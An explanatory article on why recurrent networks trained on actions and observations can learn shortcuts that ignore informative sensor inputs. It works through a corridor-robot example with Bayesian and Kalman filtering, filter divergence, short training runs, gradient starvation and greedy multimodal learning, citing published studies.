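# Shortcut behaviour in recurrent networks that ignore informative inputs

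## What a recurrent network does with actions and observations

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use recurrent networks to estimate things that can't be determined from a single measurement, such as a robot's position in a building. In robotics, the sequence usually contains both observations and actions. Observations are sensor data about the world at each step, such as camera images or range readings. Actions are the commands given to the robot at each step, or the measured movement (odometry) used in their place.

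A recurrent network that receives both actions and observations should combine them to estimate the current state of the world. Some networks instead learn to ignore the observations and update their estimate from the actions alone, or to repeat what happened before. They still score well on data like their training data, but they fail when a wheel slips, when a robot starts from an unexpected place, or when a different driver chooses the actions. Machine-learning researchers call these learned rules shortcuts.

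### A robot in a corridor

Take a wheeled robot in a straight corridor. Its state $x_t$ is its distance in metres from the wall behind it. At each step it receives a command $a_t$, say "half a metre forward", and after the move a range sensor pointed at that wall returns a reading $o_t$:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + a_{t-1} + w_{t-1}, \qquad o_t = x_t + v_t$$

The term $w$ is execution noise, the random difference between an action's intended and actual effects (called process noise in filtering theory). The term $v$ is sensor noise, the random error in the observation. Every run begins at a charging dock two metres from the wall.

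The network must output the robot's position after every move. During training, a simulator supplies the true positions, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error. In *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, Liu, Walker and Jain (2026) use the same arrangement for harder systems, training a network to output the true simulator state from the noisy observation and the previous control.

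Errors in the moves add up, so a position estimated by summing the commands drifts. Range readings do not drift, but each one has new sensor noise, and in a building with repeated features, such as a row of identical doors, the same reading would fit several places. The problem is partially observable, meaning that a single observation does not determine the state. The network therefore has to draw on earlier steps.

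### The recurrent update

At each step the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest inputs, and a readout turns the hidden state into an estimate:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t = g(h_t)$$

The action has the earlier index because the command at step $t-1$ moved the robot to where the sensor took reading $o_t$. The function $f$ has the same weights at every step. Training runs the network through a whole sequence, then traces the error backwards through every application of $f$ to work out how each weight should change.

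Most recurrent networks in this field are LSTMs (long short-term memory) or GRUs (gated recurrent units), which control their memory with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. An LSTM has three gates, which set how much old memory to drop, how much new information to write and how much to output. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) describes a GRU's new hidden state as a blend of the old state and a newly computed candidate. An update gate sets the proportions, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state enters the candidate.

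Designers also choose how the action enters $f$. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) compares networks that leave the action out, networks that add its contribution to the observation's, and networks that multiply the other inputs by the action, so that each action has its own set of weights. The multiplicative version is more expressive but needs more parameters. With 15 hidden units on a small test problem, it has 510 parameters, compared with 285 for the additive version.

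None of these designs requires $f$ to depend on $o_t$. If training drives the weights on the observation to zero, the result is still a valid recurrent network with one fewer input.

### Predict, then correct

The standard of comparison is a filter, a procedure that predicts the next state from the action and then corrects the prediction with the observation. In its general form a filter works on the belief, the probability distribution over possible current states given all actions and observations so far. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Filtering in Physical Systems via Test-time Trained Flow Matching*, write the two steps with integrals. If the corridor consists of numbered cells, sums will do. The prediction step spreads the old belief $b_{t-1}$ according to what the action might have done:

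$$\bar{b}_t(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x \mid x', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(x')$$

The correction step is Bayes' rule. It multiplies each cell's predicted probability by the chance of getting the actual reading there, and rescales so that the total is one:

$$b_t(x) = \frac{p(o_t \mid x)\, \bar{b}_t(x)}{\sum_{x''} p(o_t \mid x'')\, \bar{b}_t(x'')}$$

Suppose the robot is known to be in cell 4 and receives the command to advance one cell. Moves succeed four times in five, and otherwise the robot stays where it is, so the predicted probability is 0.8 for cell 5 and 0.2 for cell 4. The sensor then reads "4", which happens with probability 0.7 in cell 4 and 0.2 in cell 5. Multiplying each prediction by the probability of that reading gives 0.14 for cell 4 and 0.16 for cell 5, which normalize to about 0.47 and 0.53. If the robot then waits a step and the sensor reads "4" again, the probability of cell 4 rises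 to 0.75.

When the noise is Gaussian and the equations are linear, as in the corridor with continuous positions, the belief is a bell curve, and a Kalman filter can track it using only its mean and variance. The filter corrects the predicted position by moving it a fraction of the way towards the reading. This fraction, called the gain, is between 0 and 1, and the noise levels determine how large it should be. When the belief has a more complicated shape, engineers often use a particle filter, which represents the distribution with a set of sample positions.

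The belief matters because a controller that acts on it can do as well as one that keeps the entire history. Karl Johan Åström worked this out in the 1960s.

### Evidence that trained networks encode the belief

A filter computes $b_t$ from $b_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$ and $o_t$. The recurrent update has the same form, with $h$ in place of $b$. So a network could learn to imitate a filter, and there is fairly good evidence that some do.

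The closest real match to the corridor is a simulated rat in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (Kanitscheider and Fiete, 2016). The rat wandered around a polygonal enclosure with noisy signals of its own speed and direction, and received a noisy distance and angle only when it touched a wall. After 5,000 training runs, an LSTM with 256 units located the rat as accurately as a particle filter that had the exact map. Adding up the self-motion signals alone did far worse, with an error that grew without bound. A linear regression on the hidden units could also predict the variances and covariance of the particle filter's belief, so the hidden state contained information about how uncertain the position was. The random, unknown starting place in each run probably mattered a lot, because it meant that no rule that ignored the walls could score well.

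Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied this question in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. They trained several kinds of recurrent network to predict the future reward of each action, and periodically estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. In their T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor and must turn towards a treasure. Only the first observation shows which side the treasure is on. With a corridor of length 50, the belief contains at most 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network below 5 bits achieved the maximal return.

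That result is weaker than it looks because every move succeeds in this version of the maze. The first observation and the actions therefore determine the state, and a network could reach 6.5 bits without using later observations to correct its estimate. The noisy environments are a better test. In one, 30% of moves went in a random direction. In another, the agent crossed a mountainside with imprecise steps and sensed only a noisy altitude. Mutual information also rose during training in these environments, and networks with more of it tended to earn more reward, with linear correlations between 0.55 and 0.60.

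The same study added variables that had no bearing on reward, along with noisy observations of them. The mutual information between the hidden state and the belief about those variables fell during training, so a network trained for reward tends to represent the part of the belief that its task needs. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) goes further and argues that for control the hidden state need only represent how the best achievable cost changes with the state, which can be a much smaller summary than the full belief.

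Other studies find belief-like hidden states in tasks without actions. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained GRUs to predict the value of upcoming rewards from odours and reward deliveries alone. After training, a linear readout of the hidden state accounted for 61% to 67% of the variance of the correct belief, compared with 38% to 41% before training. Shrinking the network made its hidden state less belief-like but barely reduced the accuracy of its value estimates, so accurate estimates don't show that a network represents beliefs. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found that recurrent networks trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence arrange their hidden states in the geometry of the Bayesian beliefs,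 while networks with random weights do not.

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), LSTMs and GRUs receive only the moves of a walker on a grid and predict the next move as well as Bayes' rule allows. Those moves determine the walker's position exactly, so the experiment shows clearly that recurrent networks can add up movements very well. A network with informative sensors may rely on this skill instead of its sensors.

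How close recurrent networks come to a filter's accuracy depends heavily on the system. Liu and colleagues trained networks of about 100,000 parameters on data alone and compared them with filters that had the correct model. For an object falling through the atmosphere, the GRU's typical error was 0.68 and the best filter's was 0.63. For a simulated quadrotor, the only one of their five systems with control inputs, the best filter's error was 0.29, while the LSTM's was 11.4 and the GRU's was 13.0. The comparison does not show whether those two networks neglected the observations, misjudged the controls or had too little capacity.

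There is evidence that a recurrent network can use actions and observations to form a belief, and that it does so under suitable training, but not that it must. Even where an experimenter can decode the belief from the hidden state, the network's output need not depend on it.

### Three rules for the corridor

At least three different rules could sit inside the corridor network after training.

- **Full filtering** predicts the position from the command and corrects it with the reading.
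- **Action-only tracking** starts from the dock and adds up the commands: $\hat{x}_t = 2 + a_0 + \dots + a_{t-1}$. It makes no use of the sensor.
- **Observation copying** reports the latest reading, $\hat{x}_t = o_t$, and makes no use of the commands or of memory.

In this example, the robot makes eight half-metre moves, which should take it to 6 metres. The table gives each rule's final error in metres. The filter here has a gain of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

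| What happens on the run | Full filtering | Action-only tracking | Observation copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move and every reading is exact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The fifth move fails | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The last reading is 0.40 too long | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Both faults occur | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

After the failed move, the filter's prediction is half a metre too far along, and each later reading halves the remaining error. Action-only tracking never corrects its error. Full filtering is the only one of the three rules that limits the error from both faults, though it is not the best on every row.

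The three rules give the same answers on the first row, so training error cannot distinguish them if the training set contains only such runs. Noisy data can also produce a near tie. With execution noise of 2 millimetres per move, sensor noise of 1 centimetre and 25 moves per run, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.7 centimetres for action-only tracking, 1 centimetre for observation copying and 0.4 centimetres for a well-tuned filter. All three would get full marks on a benchmark that accepts any answer within 5 centimetres.

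A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails under conditions where the intended rule would still work. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term as part of a broader classification of decision rules. Whether action-only tracking counts as a shortcut depends on what the designer wants from the robot. It would be a sensible solution for a robot on rails with a motor that never misses a step, but it is a shortcut for a robot whose wheels can slip and whose designer added a range sensor for that reason.

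### Two kinds of test

Testers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the network's error on it afterwards. This is an in-distribution test, because the test and training sequences come from the same source. It can detect a network that has only memorised its training runs. If every run in the source is exact, however, it cannot distinguish the three corridor rules, no matter how many runs the tester sets aside. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers.

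An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data. In the corridor, the tester might make some moves fail, shift the dock by a metre or add noise to the sensor. Each change exposes only some rules. Failed moves ruin action-only tracking but leave observation copying with a perfect score, better than the filter's. A noisier sensor ruins observation copying but not action-only tracking. A tester who tried only one of these two changes could easily pass a network that had learned the other shortcut.

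Lambrechts and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own finding. They measured the mutual information between hidden state and belief again while the agent took some or all of its actions at random instead of following its learned policy. The information still rose over the course of training, even when all actions were random, but it was lower when more of them were. They credit the result partly to exploration, because the agents had already taken some random actions during training and so unusual histories were not entirely new to them. The test changed how actions were chosen but not how the environment responded to them, so it did not cover cases such as a robot whose wheels start to slip only after it leaves the laboratory.

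## When the training data make observations redundant

A network that ignores its range sensor may be the best possible network for its training data. If every move in those data goes exactly as intended and every run starts at the dock, the commands determine the robot's position, and a range reading adds no information about it.

### How much an observation can add

Suppose the network outputs a probability for each possible state, and the training program scores it by log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true state. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability of one half costs one bit. No network can get its average loss below the entropy of the state given the inputs, which is the uncertainty that the inputs leave open. Taking the observations away raises this floor by

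$$H(s_t \mid s_0, a_{0:t-1}) - H(s_t \mid s_0, a_{0:t-1}, o_{1:t}) = I(s_t ; o_{1:t} \mid s_0, a_{0:t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (the position $x_t$ in the corridor), $s_0$ is the starting state, and $a_{0:t-1}$ and $o_{1:t}$ are the actions and observations so far. $H$ is entropy, and the vertical bar means "given". The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the average number of bits the observations add about the current state when the starting state and actions are already known.

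The mutual information is never negative, and it can't be larger than the first term on the left. On clean data the start and the actions determine the state, so the first term is zero and the mutual information must be zero too. Even a sensor accurate to the millimetre would supply zero bits, because there is no uncertainty for it to remove.

In the earlier example, by contrast, the robot's move from cell 4 to cell 5 succeeds only four times in five. If its sensor can only read "4" or "5", the lowest average loss is 0.72 bits without the reading and 0.59 bits with it, so the reading lowers the loss by 0.13 bits. If the move always succeeded, the loss would be zero with or without the reading.

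The mutual information is an average over the training data, so rare accidents barely raise it. If one run in 1,000 contains a failed move, always at the fifth step, the uncertainty about the final position is 0.011 bits, and even a perfect sensor can't lower the average loss by more than that.

The corridor network trains on squared error instead of log-loss. There the floor is the average variance of the state given the inputs, and on clean data it is zero with or without observations. The starting position doesn't have to be one of the inputs, either. When every run begins two metres from the wall, the network can store that number in its weights. (Actions can also give the state away because of the habits of whoever chose them, which makes observations less valuable even when the moves are noisy.)

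### The best gain on clean data is zero

The Kalman filter for the corridor shows how the value of a reading depends on the two kinds of noise. Let $q$ be the variance of the execution noise and $r$ the variance of the sensor noise. Let $P_{t-1}$ be the variance of the filter's error after step $t-1$. The next move adds execution noise, so the error variance of the prediction is

$$M_t = P_{t-1} + q$$

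The filter then corrects the prediction with a gain of $K_t$. The remaining error is a mixture of the prediction's error and the reading's error, with variance

$$P_t = (1-K_t)^2 M_t + K_t^2\, r$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $K_t$ to zero gives the best gain, and substituting it back gives the new variance:

$$K_t = \frac{M_t}{M_t + r}, \qquad P_t = K_t\, r$$

After many steps the variances settle. Putting $P = Mr/(M+r)$ into the first equation gives $M^2 = qM + qr$, whose positive solution is

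$$M = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}$$

Take $q = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, so that a typical move is off by 10 centimetres and a typical reading by a metre. Then $M$ is about 0.105 and the gain is about 0.095.

If there is no execution noise ($q = 0$) and the start is known, $P_0$ and $M_1$ are both zero, so the gain is zero. The same holds at every later step, so the optimal filter for these data is action-only tracking.

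Using the sensor would make the estimates worse. On these data, a filter with a fixed gain $K$ has an error variance of $Kr/(2-K)$, which is a third of the sensor's own variance when $K$ is 0.5 and shrinks steadily as $K$ falls. If training could adjust only $K$, it would reduce it to zero. When the sensor is also exact, every gain gives zero error, so the outcome depends on the initial weights and other details of the training.

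If the moves are still exact but nothing is known beforehand about the start, the best gain at step $t$ is $1/t$. The filter can shift every old reading forward by the known moves, so it has $t$ independent measurements of the current position, and its best estimate is their average. The gain falls from 1 at the first reading to 0.01 at the hundredth, so new readings eventually barely change the estimate.

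Lower execution noise (clean moves) reduces the gain, while lower sensor noise (clean readings) raises it. *Short note on the behavior of recurrent neural network* (2019) shows the second effect in LSTMs trained on the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic test signal, with different amounts of input noise. The networks trained on noisier input relied more on their own internal dynamics and less on the data, and took longer to recover after a disturbance. Those trained on noiseless input were extremely sensitive to small perturbations but adjusted to changes in the data. The task has no actions, so the networks had no exact record of movements to rely on instead of their input.

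### Filter divergence

Engineers met a version of this problem in the 1960s, in filters they designed by hand. Anderson and Moore (1979) define divergence as when the error variance a filter computes stays bounded while its actual error becomes very large by comparison or grows without limit. They link divergence to designs that assume little or no process noise, among other causes.

Anderson and Moore give an example that closely resembles the corridor. The designer assumes that the state never changes, and that its initial variance and the sensor-noise variance are both 1. After $k$ readings the filter computes an error variance of $1/(k+1)$, and the gain shrinks in the same way. But the real state takes a random step each time, so the actual error variance grows in proportion to $k$. They call this saturation by old data, and describe such a filter as having "learned the wrong state".

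In the corridor example, suppose the true execution noise is 0.01 but the designer sets it to zero and leaves the start unknown. After 1,000 steps, the gain is 0.001. The filter's computed error is about 3 centimetres, but its actual error is typically about 1.8 metres. With the correct noise value and the same sensor, the error would be about 0.3 metres.

Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, found conditions under which the actual error stays bounded despite a wrong model. These conditions concern the stability of the error equation without its noise terms. In the corridor, this stability depends on the fraction $1-K$ of the old error that remains after each step. A gain of 0.095 leaves about 90% of the old error at each step, so it fades over time, whereas a gain of zero leaves all of it.

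Toda, Schlee and Obsharsky, three IBM engineers, reported simulations of the problem in AIAA's *Collection of Technical Papers on Guidance and Control* (1967). Their simulated spacecraft estimated its own orbit using five combinations of star trackers, landmark sightings, a horizon sensor and an altimeter. The filter began to diverge after about eight orbits with the most accurate combination and after about twelve with two others. With the two least accurate, it showed no sign of diverging over sixteen orbits. Round-off in the computer's arithmetic triggered the divergence in these runs, though the engineers name errors in the assumed model as another cause. They wrote that practical filters needed a remedy, and they added a term to the covariance matrix (the many-variable version of $P$).

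Adding to the assumed process noise has a similar effect, because it keeps the gain above zero. Anderson and Moore count this among the two easiest cures, along with giving old data exponentially less weight. They also mention adjusting the noise while the filter runs and setting a minimum value for the gain, which they call "somewhat crude".

Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, gives a reason for preferring to overstate the noise. If the equations of motion and measurement are correct, and the designer's values for the initial uncertainty and both noises are no smaller than the true ones, the computed variance is an upper bound on the actual variance. If the values are all no larger than the true ones, the computed variance is a lower bound, so the filter may understate its error. Overstating can still reduce accuracy. In an example with a spacecraft moving at constant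 speed, Nishimura set the initial variance of the speed to ten times its true value and then to half its true value, and the actual position error overshot significantly in both cases.

Assuming more process noise doesn't always correct the divergence, as Fitzgerald (1971) showed in *Divergence of the Kalman filter*. In one of the IBM simulations, which began with a large initial error, giving the readings less weight helped. Quadrupling the assumed sensor noise cut the final position error from 3,727 feet to 1,418. The engineers attributed such failures at the start of a run to nonlinearity, because the filter treats the measurement equations as linear around an estimate that is still far from the truth.

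A recurrent network trained on clean data resembles a filter whose designer set the process noise to zero, except that no one chose the network's value. Zero is also correct for the training data, so the usual remedy of assuming some process noise would raise the training error. When moves are exact, a corridor filter designed for $q = 0.01$ has a typical error of about 22 centimetres, while tracking from actions alone has none. Training that minimizes error on those runs would therefore tend to remove the safety margin that an engineer would add.

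Anderson and Moore recommend that engineers check for a warning sign by comparing the gaps between predicted and actual readings with the size and randomness that the design implies. A network that outputs only a position doesn't provide a predicted reading or a computed variance, so applying this check to it takes extra work.

### What learned filters take from their data

Some recent systems keep the structure of a Kalman filter and let a network learn the parts that are hard to specify. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one called KalmanNet, in which a GRU computes the gain. It learns without being given $q$ or $r$, from training runs with known true states, and the noise levels in those runs implicitly shape the gain. The paper also notes that a plain recurrent network, which has to learn predicting and correcting from scratch, is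 sensitive to changes in noise levels and sequence length.

*FlexKalmanNet* (2024) shows that such values can depend closely on the training dataset. Its network learns the noise settings of a Kalman filter for spacecraft motion. Training on a dataset with stronger dynamics produced larger process noise values, which made the filter respond more to measurements. With those values, the filter overreacted to sensor noise on a calmer dataset. Clean training data should have the opposite effect, making the filter respond too little when the motion becomes less predictable.

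The most detailed experiments are in *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (Kloss, Martius and Bohg, 2020). They built four kinds of filter as layers of recurrent networks, so training could adjust the motion model, the sensor model and the noise values together. One task was to follow a red disc among other moving discs across a series of images. When trained on squared error alone, all the filters tended to overestimate the process noise. In the Kalman-type filters this gave the observations more weight and reduced the tracking error, so training alone produced the engineers' cure. But the disc moved randomly, so there was real error for the observations to correct.

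In another of their experiments, with 30 distracting discs that often hid the target, training had the opposite effect. Filters that could learn only a single value for the sensor noise couldn't tell good images from bad ones, so they did best by setting the noise very high and relying mostly on their motion models. One filter learned a standard deviation of 25.4. When it could set the noise separately for each image, its values ranged from 0.9 with the disc in full view to 29.3 with the disc hidden. Its tracking error fell from 16.2 to 8.8, so the observations were far from redundant.

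### Short training runs hide the difference

Even with noisy moves, observations help little early in a run from a known start, because errors haven't built up yet. For the corridor with $q = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, the best gain at the first step is 0.0099. The table shows the mean squared error, in square metres, averaged over all steps of a run.

| Steps per run | Action-only tracking | Kalman filter | Reduction from using the sensor |
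|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0150 | 0.0147 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.066 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.089 | 82% |

A network trained on two-step runs can gain at most 2% by learning to use the sensor. If the observation is an image, the network would have to learn to extract a position from pixels for that small improvement. With 100-step runs, a network that ignored the sensor would have more than five times the filter's error.

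Kloss and colleagues encountered this problem. They trained their filters on disc-tracking sequences of 1, 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps, keeping the total number of steps per batch constant. At first they added noise to the starting state. One step was clearly too short, longer sequences helped all the filters, and the improvement levelled off after about ten steps.

They then repeated the experiment with the true starting state, and the results for one and two steps got even worse. With an accurate start, the filters could learn accurate motion models and reach a low training loss without the observations, so they "did not learn a proper sensor model". On longer test sequences, small errors accumulated, and the filters could not correct them well from the images.

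This is the closest published demonstration of the effect, but it differs from the corridor in three ways. The disc moved by itself, so the filters predicted its next state from a learned motion model rather than from actions. The filters also had separate, built-in steps for predicting and correcting, which an ordinary LSTM or GRU doesn't have. Finally, the motion was noisy, so the images were nearly useless only because the runs were short.

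Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains an ordinary recurrent network on exact moves and informative observations, then tests whether it uses the observations. The derivation predicts that such a network can ignore them without performing worse, and that training favours suppressing them when they are noisy. Recurrent networks can learn the necessary addition, as shown by those that tracked a walker on a grid from its moves alone. That they would rely on it even with a good sensor available is still a prediction.

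The simulated rat provides some evidence on the other side. Kanitscheider and Fiete also trained a version in a new enclosure every time to report its position relative to its starting point, which was therefore known by definition, as it is at the dock. After 300,000 training runs, the network still used its rare contacts with the walls. It did far better than adding up the movements, and its error was only about 50% larger than that of a particle filter with the exact map. A known start alone didn't make the observations redundant, because errors from the noisy self-motion signals kept building up.

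Some researchers now deliberately vary the noise in their training data. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) trains GRUs to correct a robot's estimated position, starting from either a Kalman-type filter or dead reckoning, which tracks position from actions alone. The 200 training runs cover a range of sensor quality and motion uncertainty, so there are errors for the observations to correct. They also include sensor outages of 6 to 27 steps, during which the network receives only the actions. Training on such data encourages a network to use observations when they arrive and to track from actions alone when they don't.

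## When observations would help but training does not use them

A network can also ignore observations that would improve its estimates. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip a little on every run, and the robot has a camera instead of a range sensor. The images contain information about the slips that the commands lack, so a network that used the images could reach a lower loss. Training may still end with a network that only adds up the commands. This solution is best on clean data but not here, yet gradient descent reaches it early and then moves away from it slowly or not at all.

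### How an easy input slows down a hard one

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. Commands are easy to learn from because they are one or two nearly exact numbers that the network only has to add up. An image, however, has thousands of pixels, so the network needs an encoder, a set of layers that turns the image into a few useful numbers. An untrained encoder's output is of little use to the layers that read it, so the encoder and those layers have to improve together.

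A very small model shows what follows. Let $a$ be the sum of the commands on a run and $x = a + w$ the robot's final position, both measured from their averages. The commands differ between runs, so $a$ has a variance of 1 square metre, while the slips $w$ have a variance of 0.01. The image shows the position exactly, but the network must learn an encoder weight $\theta$ and a readout weight $c$, which both start at 0.01. The weight $p$ on the commands starts at zero:

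$$\hat{x} = p\,a + c\,\theta\,x$$

With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the error, gradient descent on half the mean squared error changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot{p} = \mathbb{E}[e\,a], \qquad \dot{c} = \theta\,\mathbb{E}[e\,x], \qquad \dot{\theta} = c\,\mathbb{E}[e\,x]$$

At the start $\mathbb{E}[e\,x]$ is 1.01. Within about five units of training time, $p$ gets close to 1, which lowers the loss by 99% and leaves only the slips as error. $\mathbb{E}[e\,x]$ is then about 0.01, so both image weights grow a hundred times more slowly than they could have at first. The combined weight $c\theta$ takes about 360 units to reach 0.5 with the commands present, compared with about 4.6 with images alone. An engineer who stopped training after 100 units, when the loss had barely moved for 95, would get a network with an image weight of about 0.005 instead of the best value, 1.

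In this model the neglect is temporary, but weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, can make it permanent. With a decay rate of 0.2, the image weight would settle at 0.8 if the network had only images, but it falls to zero when the commands are also present because the remaining gradient is weaker than the decay. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes the same interaction among the neurons of a single network. Neurons that happen to fit the target early reduce the error that all neurons share, and weight decay then outweighs the remaining gradient on the others.

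The correlation between the two inputs also matters. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reviews results for linear networks with small starting weights and whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. These networks learn the directions most relevant to the target first, but they learn each direction independently, so learning one does not interfere with learning another. The corridor network lacks this independence because commands and images from the same run both indicate the position and are therefore strongly correlated.

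### Gradient starvation

The effect is stronger in networks that choose between classes, as the corridor network would if it had to name a numbered cell. These networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is the log-loss of the previous section. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$ and a network output $\hat{y}$, the loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-y\hat{y}})$, and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

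$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{y\hat{y}}}$$

For the logistic loss with label $y = \pm 1$ and network output $\hat{y}$, the gradient with respect to $\hat{y}$ has magnitude 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.007 when $y\hat{y}$ reaches 5. If an easy input alone makes the network that confident, the example's gradient shrinks to about a 75th of its original size for every weight, including those that read the harder input.

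*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. They analyse a very wide network, whose output stays approximately linear in its weights: $\hat{y} = \Phi_0\theta$, where $\theta$ now stands for all the weights. Let $Y$ be the diagonal matrix of labels. The singular value decomposition $Y\Phi_0 = USV^T$ separates what the network can respond to into features, and the singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. The network's response to the features is $z = SV^T\theta$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if, at the end of training,

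$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

In words, making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2, although feature 2 itself has not changed.

To find out when this happens, they follow the values of $\alpha$ for all training examples. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, these obey

$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha\,US^2U^T\right)$$

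The logarithm involves each example separately, but the matrix $US^2U^T$ couples them, so learning a strong feature lowers $\alpha$ on examples from which the network could still have learned a weak one. Pezeshki and colleagues prove the inequality for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, but only for two-class problems with cross-entropy loss in the linear regime.

The equation also suggests a remedy, which Pezeshki and colleagues call spectral decoupling. It penalizes the size of the outputs $\hat{y}$ instead of the size of the weights, so the matrix cancels and each $\alpha$ evolves on its own. They tested this on images of digits that a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, and spectral decoupling reached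 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had learned both the colour and the shapes. Because they chose the penalty's settings using the test conditions, the experiment shows that the network could have learned the shapes, but it is weaker evidence of how well the remedy works when nobody knows what will change.

Gradient starvation, in which learning a strong feature keeps a network from learning weaker ones, can be useful. If the strong feature remains reliable after training, ignoring the weak ones protects the network from overfitting.

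### Measurements of greedy learning

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured the effect in networks with two kinds of input, or modalities. Their hypothesis is that such a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and doesn't go on to learn the other. Their networks have one branch per modality, with connections that pass information between the branches. To measure how much a branch gains from the other modality, they replace the incoming information with its average over the training set and see how far accuracy falls. The conditional utilization rate is

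$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the branch for modality $m_0$ with information from $m_1$, and $A'$ its accuracy without it. In a network that recognized hand gestures from depth and colour video, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth.

A rate of 0.01 could also mean that colour was redundant. As a control, Wu and colleagues trained networks on two copies of the same input. Many of these networks still relied mainly on one copy, but which one varied by chance, so the difference between the two rates averaged zero. With two different modalities, the average difference had a magnitude of about 0.1 to 0.4 and always favoured the same modality within a dataset. A stronger penalty on the weights increased the imbalance, which is consistent with the weight-decay calculation.

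Changing how the networks train gives better evidence that they had missed something. Wu and colleagues tracked how fast the weights for each modality were changing and, when one modality got ahead, added steps that sped up learning from the other. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Best single input | Ordinary joint training | Rebalanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured and grey copies | 99.1 | 45.3 | 91.0 |
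| 3D objects, front and rear views | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Hand gestures, trained from scratch | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
| Hand gestures, pretrained | 79.0 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

In the digit task, colour predicted the label well in training but poorly afterwards, and joint training cut accuracy by more than half. In the other three rows, rebalancing gains 0.4 to 1.3 points, and for gestures the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Greedy learning greatly reduced performance when the fast input stopped being reliable, but had a fairly small effect otherwise.

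The closest match to the corridor is a study of robot arms. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate demonstrations using camera images, with or without proprioception, the robot's readings of its gripper's position and opening. The gripper always started in the same place, but the objects' starting positions varied. Adding proprioception lowered the success rate in all eight simulated tasks and all six real ones. For picking up and placing an object, it fell from 91.8% to 78.4%.

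Lu and colleagues explain this with the gradient for the image encoder, which contains the prediction error as a factor, as in the small model above. The gripper readings reduce that error quickly, which also shrinks the gradient. To find when this harms performance, they let the camera-only network perform an assembly task and substituted the other network's actions for ten steps at a time. The substitution did little harm during steady movements but clearly lowered success when the arm had to find its next target. They then reduced the gradient for the proprioceptive branch around such moments. The loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower, and success at picking and placing rose to 94.2%. Randomly hiding the gripper readings during training gave 86.4%, although it worked better than the gradient method on one other task. These policies use transformers to process sequences, comparing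 all recent steps directly, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show it in a recurrent network.

### What recent work disputes

Researchers broadly agree that joint training can leave an input underused. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) notes that earlier studies found this with many ways of combining inputs, and *Modality Competition* (2022) proves that a jointly trained network can do worse than one trained on the best single input when the branches meet only near the output. Researchers disagree about whether the favoured input also suffers. In *AIM* (2025), a network trained on sound and video learned the sound about as well as a sound-only network, but its video branch did much worse than a video-only network. *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (2025) finds that combining inputs weakens the gradient to every encoder,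 so the favoured input suffers too.

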